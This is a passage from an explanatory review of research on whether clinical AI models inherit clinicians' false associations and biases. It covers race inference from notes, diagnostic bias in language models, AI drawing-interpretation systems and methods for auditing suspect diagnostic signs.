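At least one association probably came from a few patients in the training data, rather than from a clinician's false belief or a real difference in risk between otherwise similar patients. All three models predicted slightly lower mortality when a note described the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that they were mostly young.

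The differences in diagnosis rates between men and women in the training data were about ten times as large as the differences in the models' predictions, and van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models only partly inherited the data's biases. However, men and women in the training data also differ in age, symptoms and medical history, while the test changes only the words for gender in each note. Even a model that had learned every pattern in the data would therefore show a smaller difference in the test.

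### Race in notes that do not mention it

Deleting demographic words from notes doesn't prevent a model from inferring a patient's race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes for 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 in New York. Models could still distinguish Black from white patients, with AUROCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two physicians who each read ten of the edited notes identified the patient's race correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

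Some of the clues reflected real differences in illness, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others seem to reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write. Words such as "bruising", "reddened" and "pale" strongly indicated that a patient was white, although there is no medical reason for Black patients to bruise less often. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may have missed these signs on darker skin, but they could not establish this from the notes alone. The word "demanding" appeared in the New York notes of 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of white patients.

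Unequal recording could mislead even a model trained on accurate outcomes. Suppose bruising is equally common in Black patients and other patients, and predicts a bleeding disorder equally well in both groups, but nurses record it half as often in Black patients. A model that relies on recorded bruising would miss more bleeding disorders in Black patients.

Adam and colleagues also tested whether a model could use the hidden clues to race to reproduce unequal treatment. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, and invented treatment decisions that favored white patients. When the invented gap in treatment was 10 percentage points, a model trained on those decisions recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients than for white patients. When the invented gap was 30 points,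 the gap in recommendations was nearly 10 points. The model's gaps were smaller than the invented ones because it could infer race only imperfectly.

This experiment shows that a model can use race to copy a biased decision even when race is never explicitly mentioned. The researchers made up the treatment decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how biased real ones are.

### False beliefs in general models

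In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) tested whether four general chatbots, including GPT-4, would repeat specific false beliefs about race. They asked each chatbot nine questions, five times each. Some questions were about misconceptions, such as a supposed difference in skin thickness between Black and white people, and others were about how to calculate kidney function or lung capacity. All four gave race-based answers at least some of the time, though often inconsistently.

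These beliefs are invalid, and earlier research had found some of them among medical trainees. But the chatbots could have learned them without medical records. Standard formulas for kidney function adjusted for race for many years, until American kidney specialists recommended a new formula in 2021. The older formulas appeared in textbooks, guidelines and online calculators. The results are also from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

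Models can also exaggerate a real difference. According to *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. It made the patient Black 97 percent of the time. Sarcoidosis is indeed more common among Black Americans. But even if it were three times as common, and Black people made up 13 percent of the population, they would account for only about 31 percent of cases:

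$$\frac{3 \times 13}{3 \times 13 + 87} \approx 0.31$$

As with doctors' apparent overweighting of chest pain, the association is real but weaker than GPT-4's answers suggest. GPT-4 may have learned the exaggeration from teaching cases, which tend to feature typical patients. Someone who asks for a case of a disease may want a typical one, so the result doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 would misjudge the risk of sarcoidosis in an actual patient.

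### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

A model can also apply an association instead of reading what the note records. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the social history sections of notes from MIMIC-III and asked whether each patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or neither. Human annotators had already identified what each note recorded. The researchers counted how often a model reported drug use where the note documented none.

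The general model Llama 3.1 70B did this in 66 percent of notes that documented alcohol use, compared with 29 percent of the others. The figures for smoking were similar, at 61 and 30 percent. People who drink or smoke heavily are more likely to use drugs, so the association may well be valid in the population. But the model should not have based its answer on it, because the task was to report what the clinician had written. If someone copied the model's answer into the record, it would look like a documented fact about the patient.

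The researchers deleted the mention of alcohol to check whether it caused the errors. The error rate fell from 66 to 55 percent, closing less than a third of the gap with notes without alcohol use, which had a rate of 29 percent. Something else in these notes, perhaps mentions of smoking, must explain most of the difference.

The model also made these errors more often for men (71 percent) than for women (54 percent). The percentages imply that only about 145 notes documented alcohol use without drug use, 41 of them women's, so part of this gap could be due to chance.

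Sakib and colleagues suspect that the association came from pretraining, and their fine-tuning results fit that explanation. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly reported drug use in 73 percent of the notes with alcohol use before fine-tuning, and in 32 percent after fine-tuning on notes from the same collection. The improvement makes sense because the annotators who labeled the notes recorded only what each note documented. Labels from clinicians who assumed that drinkers use drugs could have had the opposite effect.

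Adapting a model for medicine did not eliminate the error. Even when given three worked examples, Med42, a medical version of Llama, made it in 67 percent of notes with alcohol use, and Llama 3.1 70B made it in 48 percent. All of these models date from 2024, and the study doesn't show whether later ones have improved.

### Diagnosing eating disorders

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) used invented cases to test whether a patient's demographic group affects a psychiatric diagnosis. They wrote 1,152 short case descriptions, each with an opening that gave the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and type of residence. Half described clear cases of anorexia nervosa, and the other half were ambiguous, with some features of anorexia and some of other disorders, especially depression. The descriptions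 in each matched pair differed in only one detail of the opening.

Ten general-purpose models had to give a single diagnosis for each case: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, and two each from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. They diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case regardless of the patient's group, but in ambiguous cases their diagnoses depended heavily on the group.

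| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino or Latina | 7.4% | 71% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |

According to research that McCalla and colleagues cite, clinicians tend to picture a patient with anorexia as a thin, affluent white girl. Some of the results fit this stereotype, including the lower rates of anorexia diagnoses for Black, Latino and low-income patients. But the models also contradicted it by diagnosing anorexia considerably more often in men than in women, and in 46.4 percent of Asian patients, nearly twice the rate for white patients. If the models had simply absorbed clinicians' stereotypes, one would expect them to diagnose anorexia more often in women.

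A real difference in prevalence can justify different diagnoses for the same symptoms. Bayes' rule shows how. If $S$ is the set of symptoms, $D$ the disorder and $g$ the patient's group, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid S, g)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S, g)} = \frac{P(S \mid D, g)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D, g)} \times \frac{P(D \mid g)}{P(\text{not } D \mid g)}$$

The last term is the odds of the disorder in the group before anyone considers the symptoms. Anorexia is much more common in women, so unless the symptoms mean something different in men, the same ambiguous case should be more likely to be anorexia in a woman than in a man. The models' gender difference therefore contradicts both the clinical stereotype and the prevalence.

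Taken at face value, the ethnic differences in depression diagnoses are too large to be a sensible adjustment for prevalence. But the test required a single answer, which McCalla and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the differences. Suppose a model puts depression at 48 percent and anorexia at 52 percent for a white patient, and the reverse for a Black patient. Its estimates differ by only 4 points, but it gives the two patients different diagnoses every time.

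The wording of the cases also affects what counts as an error. In one ambiguous description, the patient denied being preoccupied with food or weight, and an assessment of body image found nothing unusual. Both details count against anorexia, so depression could be a reasonable diagnosis, and a higher rate of anorexia diagnoses isn't necessarily more accurate. This wording was the same for every group, so it cannot explain the differences between groups.

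The experiment is strong evidence that the patient's description changed the diagnosis, because nothing else differed. McCalla and colleagues make clear that it cannot show where the association came from. The effect of ethnicity on depression diagnoses appeared in all ten models, which suggests a common source in their training text or in how companies train them to answer. Gender effects varied, and two of the smaller models diagnosed anorexia more often in women. The researchers collected most of the answers in October 2025 and left out GPT-5, which was already available, and Google's Gemini models.

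### Errors that resemble clinicians' biases

Researchers often describe language models' mistakes with terms from the psychology of clinical judgment, which can make it seem that the models learned these mistakes from clinicians. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4-32k's step-by-step explanations of its answers to questions about real notes from 64 patients with breast, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Two reviewers looked for the first mistake in each explanation.

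GPT-4 made errors in 23.1 percent of its 1,422 answers. Most were reasoning errors, and the most common types included what the researchers call confirmation bias and anchoring bias. Recommendations with reasoning errors departed from treatment guidelines more often, and clinicians who did not know which answers contained errors rated those recommendations as worse for patients.

In people, "confirmation bias" usually means favoring evidence that supports what they already believe, but the reviewers used the term when GPT-4 left out a step to check that a piece of information was appropriate for its answer. A model could skip that step without having learned any false association from clinicians. Kenaston and colleagues did not have clinicians answer the same questions, so they could not tell whether people would have made the same mistakes. They also removed the physician's assessment and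 plan from the prostate cancer notes, so GPT-4 could not copy the physician's conclusions from those sections.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes the resemblance between models' errors and clinicians' biases as superficial, and attributes the models' errors to statistical correlations in their training data and limited causal reasoning. Some classifications name errors after a presumed cause. For example, *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* defines availability bias partly as preferring a diagnosis that is probably overrepresented in the model's training data, but a reviewer who sees only a wrong answer can't know whether overrepresentation caused it.

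Newer models still make such errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred that a patient had HIV because the patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, drugs that can prevent or treat infections in people with weakened immune systems. It then diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The patient was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs after a transplant for lymphoma, which had come back.

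The association between these drugs and HIV is real, and the model could have learned it from any pharmacology textbook. Its mistake was to give the association too much weight when there were other reasons to prescribe the drugs. The clue was a prescription, so this is also an example of a care-process signal misleading a model. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

In some tests, the question contains the misleading association. *BiasMedQA* adds a sentence to medical exam questions that nudges the reader toward a wrong answer. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used it to compare Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with versions designed to reason before answering, and concludes that reasoning did not protect against the biases. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that six models diagnosed simulated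 patients much less accurately when the patients' statements were biased, with the largest drops in the less capable models. These results show that models are suggestible, which is a serious problem for a system that reads clinicians' opinions, but they don't show that the models held the false association before the test supplied it.

### When the note itself is biased

A model that reads real clinical notes will often encounter stigmatizing language. A large study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found it in 42.8 to 59.1 percent of certain types of notes, depending on the type. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that such language skews language models' decisions, and distinguishes wording that blames patients, wording that casts doubt on what they say and wording that maligns their character. For example,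 if a physician writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain, a model might give the pain less weight.

Here the clinician's opinion reaches the model through its input, not its training. The effect could be partly legitimate, since a physician who doubts a patient's account may have a good reason. To find out whether the doubt is a valid sign, researchers would have to track the outcomes of patients whose notes expressed it.

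Some AI software drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians approved. They found stigmatizing terms in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the final versions. Clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them.

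The researchers counted terms from a fixed list, so their counts don't show whether a word was unfair in its context. Still, their comparison separates what clinicians added from what the software wrote. The final notes combine the two without marking which is which, so a model later trained on them would learn from both.

### Whether a model can converge on correct diagnoses

*The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) goes much further than these studies, arguing that language models cannot learn to diagnose reliably from health records, no matter how many they are trained on. The argument is about statistical consistency, which means that an estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

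Let $\theta_0$ be the true probability of each disease given a patient's actual symptoms, and $\theta^*$ what a model learns from unlimited records. The preprint proposes that

$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$$

where the three added terms are errors from inaccurately recorded symptoms, from patients with several diseases, and from the selection of people who appear in the records. If the errors do not disappear with more data, the model never reaches the truth.

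The argument depends on the models learning from health records. Lang1 and similar models do, but the preprint applies its conclusion to language models in general, including GPT-4o. It acknowledges that companies do not disclose what their medical models trained on, and that GPT-4o may have learned better associations from medical literature than those in the preprint's simulation. If so, errors in health records do not limit what GPT-4o can learn.

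The claim about inaccurate symptoms is partly right. Clinicians record symptoms differently, and more notes from the same clinicians will not change that. In the preprint's hypothetical example, 80 percent of patients with heart failure are short of breath, and experienced doctors document this 90 percent of the time and medical students 60 percent. According to the preprint, if students write 60 percent of the notes, the records will show shortness of breath in 72 percent of these patients. But if the documentation rates apply only to patients who are short of breath, the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.72, or about 58 percent.

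A wrong symptom rate also doesn't necessarily lead to wrong diagnoses. Suppose notes record shortness of breath for 58 of 100 patients with heart failure and 65 of 900 patients without it. A model that trains on these notes, with correct diagnoses as labels, will learn that a patient with recorded shortness of breath has a 47 percent chance of heart failure (58 out of 123). That estimate is right for such patients as long as clinicians keep writing notes the same way, but it would be wrong at a hospital where they write them differently.

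The preprint's equations for recording errors cover symptoms but not diagnoses. Errors in the diagnoses would make a stronger case, as in the fingernail example, where the physician records the flecks accurately but gets the diagnosis wrong.

The claim about multiple diseases is the weakest. With 100 possible diseases, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. The preprint says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is estimated at around $10^{80}$. More importantly, a model doesn't need to see every combination, because it can learn how diseases affect symptoms and apply this to new combinations. Rare interactions between diseases are hard to learn, but largely because there are too few examples, and more data would help.

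The claim about selection is sound for patients unlike those in the records. In people who avoid doctors or lack insurance, the same symptoms may come from different diseases. But for someone who comes to the same hospital in the usual way, a disease's rate among that hospital's patients is more relevant than its rate in the whole population.

Even if all three errors persisted, the preprint's conclusion would not follow. The preprint does not show how large the errors are or rule out that they partly cancel. A model can also have slightly wrong probabilities and still choose the right diagnosis. If the true chance of pneumonia is 80 percent and the model estimates 72 percent, it still ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. The same reasoning would imply that physicians cannot diagnose, since they also learn from incomplete histories and an unrepresentative group of patients.

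The preprint also reports an experiment with GPT-4o on 50 cases from clinics in Bangladesh. GPT-4o's first choice matched the physician-approved diagnosis in 62 percent of them. Its first choice changed in 34 percent of cases when the researchers replaced one symptom with a vague one such as "mild fatigue", and also in 34 percent when they removed the main complaint. It changed in only 8 percent when they added a vague symptom without changing the others.

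Half of the records behind these cases listed no more than two symptoms, so removing one could take away most of the information. A careful physician might change the diagnosis too, but the researchers tested no physicians. They also counted a change from "diabetes follow-up" to "diabetes" as a different diagnosis. They compared GPT-4o's 62 percent with 94.7 percent for ClinicalAssist, a different kind of diagnostic system, but all 50 cases were ones that ClinicalAssist had diagnosed correctly.

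The experiment shows that GPT-4o's answers can depend heavily on how completely someone records a patient's symptoms. It does not test the convergence argument. A test would require training models on increasing numbers of records and comparing their diagnoses with an independent measure of disease.

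## AI interpretation of drawings, and tests with no correlation present

Developers of AI systems that interpret people's drawings take many of the associations from clinicians' handbooks and build them in. The origin of these associations is therefore clearer than in language models, where it is often hard to tell whether an association came from clinicians or from somewhere else. Several of the drawing systems automate the House-Tree-Person test, which is related to the Draw-a-Person test that the Chapmans studied. A person draws a house, a tree and a human figure, and an examiner infers emotions and personality from details such as the size of the house or the shape of the branches.

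### Agreement with experts

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy*, collected 307 drawings that six experts had already interpreted, and had Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that can read images, interpret them too. Another model turned each interpretation into a vector of 2,048 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers compared the model's vectors with the experts' using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was about 0.75, which they considered close enough for practical use.

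That figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of agreement. All the texts discuss a house, a tree and a person in the language of psychology, so any two of them would be somewhat similar. The least similar pair still scored 0.56. Wen and colleagues did not report how closely the model's interpretations matched what experts had written about other people's drawings. If the average for those mismatched pairs were 0.70, the particular drawing would explain very little of the agreement. Two of the experts have also published books on interpreting drawings, which Qwen may have seen in training.

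A better measure of agreement would still not show that the interpretations are true. Suppose a model and an expert both rate people's anxiety from their drawings, and their ratings have a correlation of $a$. If the expert's ratings have a correlation of $b$ with the people's actual anxiety, the model's correlation with actual anxiety can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}$$

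If $a$ is 0.75 and $b$ is zero, the model's correlation can be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.66. The model could be fairly accurate or badly misleading, and its agreement with the expert would not show which. If $b$ were 0.9, the model's correlation would have to be at least 0.39. Agreement with an expert is therefore good evidence that the model is accurate only if the expert has already been shown to be accurate.

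Wen and colleagues also want to make the test more consistent, which is a reasonable aim. In *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2023) note that some researchers interpret a chimney as a sign of family conflict and others as a sign of warmth and support. A model that always interpreted chimneys the same way would remove this inconsistency, but its interpretation might be wrong.

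### Agreement among models

In another part of the project, Wen and colleagues had three newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, interpret each drawing separately. A fourth model merged the reports, treating interpretations that the models shared as "reliable findings" and those from only one model as needing verification.

As with pooling clinicians' judgments, agreement among models is worth more if their mistakes differ. Suppose half of the people in a sample have a disorder, and each model is right about 70 percent of them, whether they are ill or healthy. If the models' errors are unrelated, the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

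$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

But if all three models apply the same rule from the same books, they will always agree, and their answer will be right only 70 percent of the time. If the rule is worthless, their answer will be right half the time. A reader of a unanimous report cannot tell which of these cases applies.

In the project's own example, a 45-year-old man drew a house with smoke rising from the chimney, and all three models interpreted the house and its smoke as a symbol of safety. Yet Guo and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that people with mental disorders drew smoking chimneys more often. This doesn't mean that the man had a disorder, or even that the smoke meant anything in his case. But the merged report treated the safety interpretation as reliable, even though it conflicts with the data on patients.

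### Teachers' ratings and handbook rules

In *PsyDraw*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a system of the same name that uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a report on each drawing and decide whether the child needs professional attention. The test involved 290 pupils at a Chinese primary school for children whose parents have moved away for work. The school's psychology teachers compared the reports with their own observations of the pupils, so the standard came partly from outside the drawings. They rated 71 percent of the reports as highly consistent with those observations and less than 3 percent as having low consistency.

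The teachers knew things about their pupils that they could not have learned from a drawing, so their opinions are a better standard than another interpretation of the same drawing. However, they rated finished reports instead of assessing the children independently, and the reports contain statements that would fit almost anyone. One sample report describes its subject as emotionally stable but suggests working on "potential feelings of loneliness" and on feeling overwhelmed in certain situations. People readily accept such descriptions as accurate, a tendency called the Barnum effect. A harder test would have teachers pick out a pupil's report from among several.

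PsyDraw issued warnings for 90 of the 290 pupils (31 percent). This figure measures only how often the system gave a warning, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of how urgently these communities need support. The researchers designed PsyDraw to issue a warning in uncertain cases, and teachers rated 59 percent of its warnings as highly consistent, compared with 77 percent of its other reports. Several rural schools already use it for early screening, and its developers say that professionals should supervise its use.

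The handbooks have a more direct role in PICK, a system that Ma, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like Experts*, built mainly on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers extracted 4,879 rules from books on psychology and drawing interpretation, such as that a neck painted black indicates anxiety. They used the rules to train a small language model that judges how positive or negative a description of a drawing is. This model then supplied the reward for training another model to pick out psychologically meaningful features. For a judgment $p$ divided between "positive" and "negative", the reward is

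$$r = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the judgment is evenly divided. A feature judged 50 percent positive and 50 percent negative earns a reward of 0, one judged 90 percent negative earns 0.53, and one judged entirely negative earns 1. The reward does not depend on whether the person who made the drawing was ill. Training therefore favors features to which the handbooks give a strong meaning, even if that meaning is wrong. In one example, the system described a house with a peaked roof, and the rules linked this to "feeling trapped".

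Ma and colleagues tested PICK on two sets of drawings with very different labels. The larger set has 2,093 drawings by college students, and its labels mainly follow the House-Tree-Person test's criteria. PICK identified 46 percent of the students labelled as having a mental health problem, and 38 percent of the students it flagged had that label. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 41.7, compared with 17.8 for a version without the rules or the feature-finding model. The handbook rules evidently helped PICK predict labels based on similar rules. As with the clinic of 1,000 patients, using a worthless sign would raise the system's score on this kind of test.

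The labels for the other set, which has 257 children's drawings, came from a symptom questionnaire. The reported percentages imply that 48 of these children were in the test group:

| Problem | Children with it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PICK's accuracy | Accuracy if no child is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 4 | 1 | 1 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Anxiety | 7 | 5 | 11 | 72.9% | 85.4% |
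| Depression | 6 | 6 | 14 | 70.8% | 87.5% |

PICK was never more accurate than labelling every child healthy. But accuracy is a poor measure when few children have a problem, because a system that flags no one can be highly accurate and still useless for screening. PICK flagged all six children with depression. If it had flagged 20 of the 48 at random, it would have caught all six only about three times in a thousand. This is some evidence that the drawings contained information about depression, though six children are far too few to establish how much. Ma and colleagues say the system is not intended for clinical use.

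### Drawings compared with symptoms

Some features of drawings are probably associated with mental disorders. Guo and colleagues combined 30 studies with 6,295 participants and examined the 50 features that appeared in the data at least three times. Of these, 39, including very simple drawings and houses without doors, predicted whether a person had a mental disorder. Tree scars and smokeless chimneys did not.

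Guo and colleagues measured these associations as odds ratios. The ratio for a smoking chimney was 2.27, so if 10 percent of healthy people drew one, about 20 percent of people with a disorder would. In a population where 10 percent have a disorder, 18 percent of the people who drew a smoking chimney would have a disorder. A psychologist might reasonably give this sign some weight, but diagnosing a disorder from it alone would be wrong most of the time. The ratio fell to 1.73 when the researchers adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished.

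There are other reasons to think the review overstates how well drawings predict disorders. It found 341 features in the literature and left out those that appeared fewer than three times, so it may favor features that researchers kept using because they had worked before. Some features, such as a "bizarre tree", also depend on the scorer's judgment, and a scorer who knows which drawings came from patients may see more bizarre trees in them.

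Even a valid sign may not have the meaning given in the handbooks. Guo and colleagues interpret a missing door as psychological defensiveness, but a person with severe depression or schizophrenia may simply put less effort into the drawing and leave out the door along with other details. The review provides much stronger evidence that missing doors are associated with illness than that they reflect defensiveness.

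Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The House-Tree-Person test is not valid for the prediction of mental health*, found no reliable association between mental health problems and the drawing features that earlier studies had linked to them. They then collected drawings and depression scores from 4,196 Chinese children and adolescents and trained neural networks on the whole drawings, in case researchers had overlooked useful features. The networks learned to recognize houses, trees and people but could not distinguish the drawings of depressed participants from the others.

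This sample is about six times as large as the largest in Guo and colleagues' review. Another network might succeed where these failed, but these networks could evidently process the drawings, so they should have easily found any strong and widespread sign of depression. Ma and colleagues cite the paper, but as an example of a network that can classify houses, trees and people.

A smaller study, *Children's house-tree-person drawings as a window into mental health* (Önol, 2025), also found little association between drawings and symptoms. Önol scored drawings by 93 children on seven kinds of features and compared the scores with questionnaires completed by the children and their caregivers. None of the regression models significantly predicted symptoms overall. Two narrower associations appeared, one between aggressive or disruptive behavior and more detailed drawings, and the other between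 trauma symptoms and more problematic drawings of people. With so many possible combinations of features and symptoms, one would expect a few such results by chance. However, a study of 93 children would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time, so Önol's results do not rule out weak associations.

In contrast, *Feature analysis of depression patients' house-tree-person drawings using convolutional neural networks* (Liu and Ye, 2025) reports that a network distinguished people with depression from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.96. The study used 1,020 drawings by adults aged 25 to 30, with labels based on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians usually complete after an interview. These labels involve judgment, but a clinician's beliefs about drawings need not have influenced them. In this respect they are much better than the labels for the college students' drawings.

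The sample makes the task easier than ordinary screening. It consists of 432 healthy people, 336 with moderate depression and 252 with severe depression, but has no group with mild depression, whose drawings would probably be the hardest to distinguish from those of healthy people. The network also had a suspiciously high AUROC of 1.00 for distinguishing moderate from severe depression. Patients just above and just below the Hamilton scale's cutoff for severe depression are about equally ill, and different interviewers might put them in different groups. A network that almost never ranks such patients wrongly may be using something other than their depression. For example, if the groups made their drawings in different places, it could be using differences in the paper or scanner.

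Both neural network studies could still be partly right. Liu and Ye report that their network relied on features such as the clarity of lines and the amount of detail, which severe depression could plausibly affect. Lin and colleagues studied children and adolescents, many of whom may have had much milder symptoms. A network trained on symptoms might therefore detect serious illness from how a person draws, but this would not support the handbooks' claims about chimneys and roofs.

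### Treatments that made no difference

The drawing systems inherit associations by design. But a model might also infer a correlation that is absent from its data, as the Chapmans' students did, even if it has not learned that association from clinicians. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* with 1,000 null contingencies, each a list of 20 to 100 patients showing who had received a treatment and who had recovered. In one list, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not take it, so the recovery rate was 50 percent in both groups.

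The researchers asked three models from 2024 to rate how effective each treatment was, from 0 for "non-effective" to 100 for "totally effective". Each model rated every list ten times. The researchers counted any answer above 0 as a sign of bias.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

The lists covered 100 combinations of treatment and illness. Some were real, such as paracetamol for fever or acupuncture for back pain. Others had invented names, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", or neutral ones, such as "Medicine Y" for "Disease X". The invented and neutral treatments scored, if anything, slightly higher than the real ones. No clinician has ever written that Glimber works, so the models could not have learned this from medical records. The high ratings more likely reflect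 a general tendency in how the models answered.

People behaved differently in Boggiano and colleagues' experiment, where students stopped seeing a correlation between rewards and interest once the labels were "X" and "Y". The comparison isn't exact, because "Medicine Y" is still a medicine and people generally expect medicines to help. Carro and colleagues also wrote in their instructions for the invented and neutral treatments that the treatment could "potentially" resolve the illness immediately. In a fully neutral version, the only question would be whether X goes with Y.

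The response scale may have raised the ratings too. The correct answer was the lowest point on the scale, so any error could only raise the average. The instructions described 50 as "quite effective" and had no label for a treatment that might help a little, and 50 was the median answer from both Claude and Gemini. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that measures designed for people may partly explain the results. The models also had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the two recovery rates and compare them.

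Zero is also not obviously the right answer for every list. With only six untreated patients, a real difference of 30 percentage points could easily fail to show up. A doctor who already knows that paracetamol reduces fever should not conclude from 32 patients that it does nothing. This defense of nonzero ratings is weaker for Glimber, which nobody knows anything about, and it could hardly justify an average rating of 76.

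In every list, the treatment made no difference, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher. If GPT-4o mini gave 76 to a useless drug and 95 to a good one, its ratings would be too high but would still reflect the evidence. If it gave both drugs 76, its ratings would not reflect the evidence at all, which would be a much more serious problem in a hospital.

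Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same lists, so their results do not show whether the models are worse than doctors or patients. They note that people also make mistakes on this task. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on a different kind of causal problem and found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini Pro were often closer to the correct answers than people were. Participants in that study judged how likely one event was given information about others, so doing well on it does not show that a model would detect two equal recovery rates in a list of patients.

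Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. Many of them work through a problem before answering, and a model that calculated both recovery rates would probably detect that they were equal. But doctors rarely present their evidence as a list with a question about effectiveness at the end. A model that reads a long medical record would have to identify that a comparison was needed, then find the patients who had not received the treatment.

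## Finding and correcting inherited associations

A hospital can check whether a model has learned a false belief from its clinicians if it knows which belief to look for and can find out independently of them which patients have the disorder. Correcting the model is harder, and clinicians who share the belief may have trouble noticing the error.

### Testing one suspect sign

Suppose someone suspects that a hospital's model for predicting zinc deficiency relies too heavily on white flecks on the fingernails. The hospital can compare the rates of zinc deficiency in patients with and without flecks, according to clinicians' recorded diagnoses, blood tests of randomly chosen patients, and the model's predictions.

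| | Flecks | No flecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' diagnoses | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Blood tests | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Model's average prediction | 26% | 10% | 16 points |

In this example, flecks have a weak association with the deficiency, perhaps because both are more common in people with poor diets. Clinicians overstate the association by 16 percentage points and the model by 12. If $c$, $p$ and $m$ are the differences for clinicians, patients and the model, the share of the clinicians' error that the model reproduces is

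$$\frac{m-p}{c-p} = \frac{16-4}{20-4} = 0.75$$

A share near 0 means the model follows the patients, and a share near 1 means it follows the clinicians. If $c$ and $p$ are about equal, the clinicians have no error for the model to inherit, so the ratio is meaningless.

Naming the sign requires only a reason to suspect it, such as a survey of clinicians like the Chapmans' or a study that failed to confirm the sign. The clinicians' association can be estimated from ordinary records, but only if they note the sign equally carefully for every patient, so someone who doesn't know the diagnoses should examine the nails of a sample of patients.

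Measuring the association between flecks and the disease among patients requires giving an accurate test to people chosen at random. If flecks are rare, the hospital should draw equal numbers of patients with and without them. At a disease rate of about 10 percent, testing 100 patients in each group would measure the difference in disease rates to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large error. Measuring it to within 2.5 points would take about 1,100 patients in each group. The model must make its predictions for these patients from their records before the test, because the result would show whether they have the disease.

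The model may also be responding to something correlated with flecks, such as a note about diet. To check, the hospital can delete mentions of flecks from patients' records and run the model again. If the average prediction for those patients falls from 26 to 14 percent, the model was using the flecks themselves.

This still doesn't prove that the model learned the error from clinicians. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that neither removing one input nor ranking inputs by importance can establish how much clinicians' judgment contributed to a model's performance. A stronger test is to retrain the model on the same patients and inputs, using blood test results instead of diagnoses as the labels. If the excess weight on flecks disappears, the diagnoses caused it. But retraining needs far more tested patients than the audit does,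 and a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it.

### Why the sign should be named first

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra search for anything suspicious in models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and mixed in eight unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra could only send the models data on invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that the researchers had written for those kinds of flaw found all 24.

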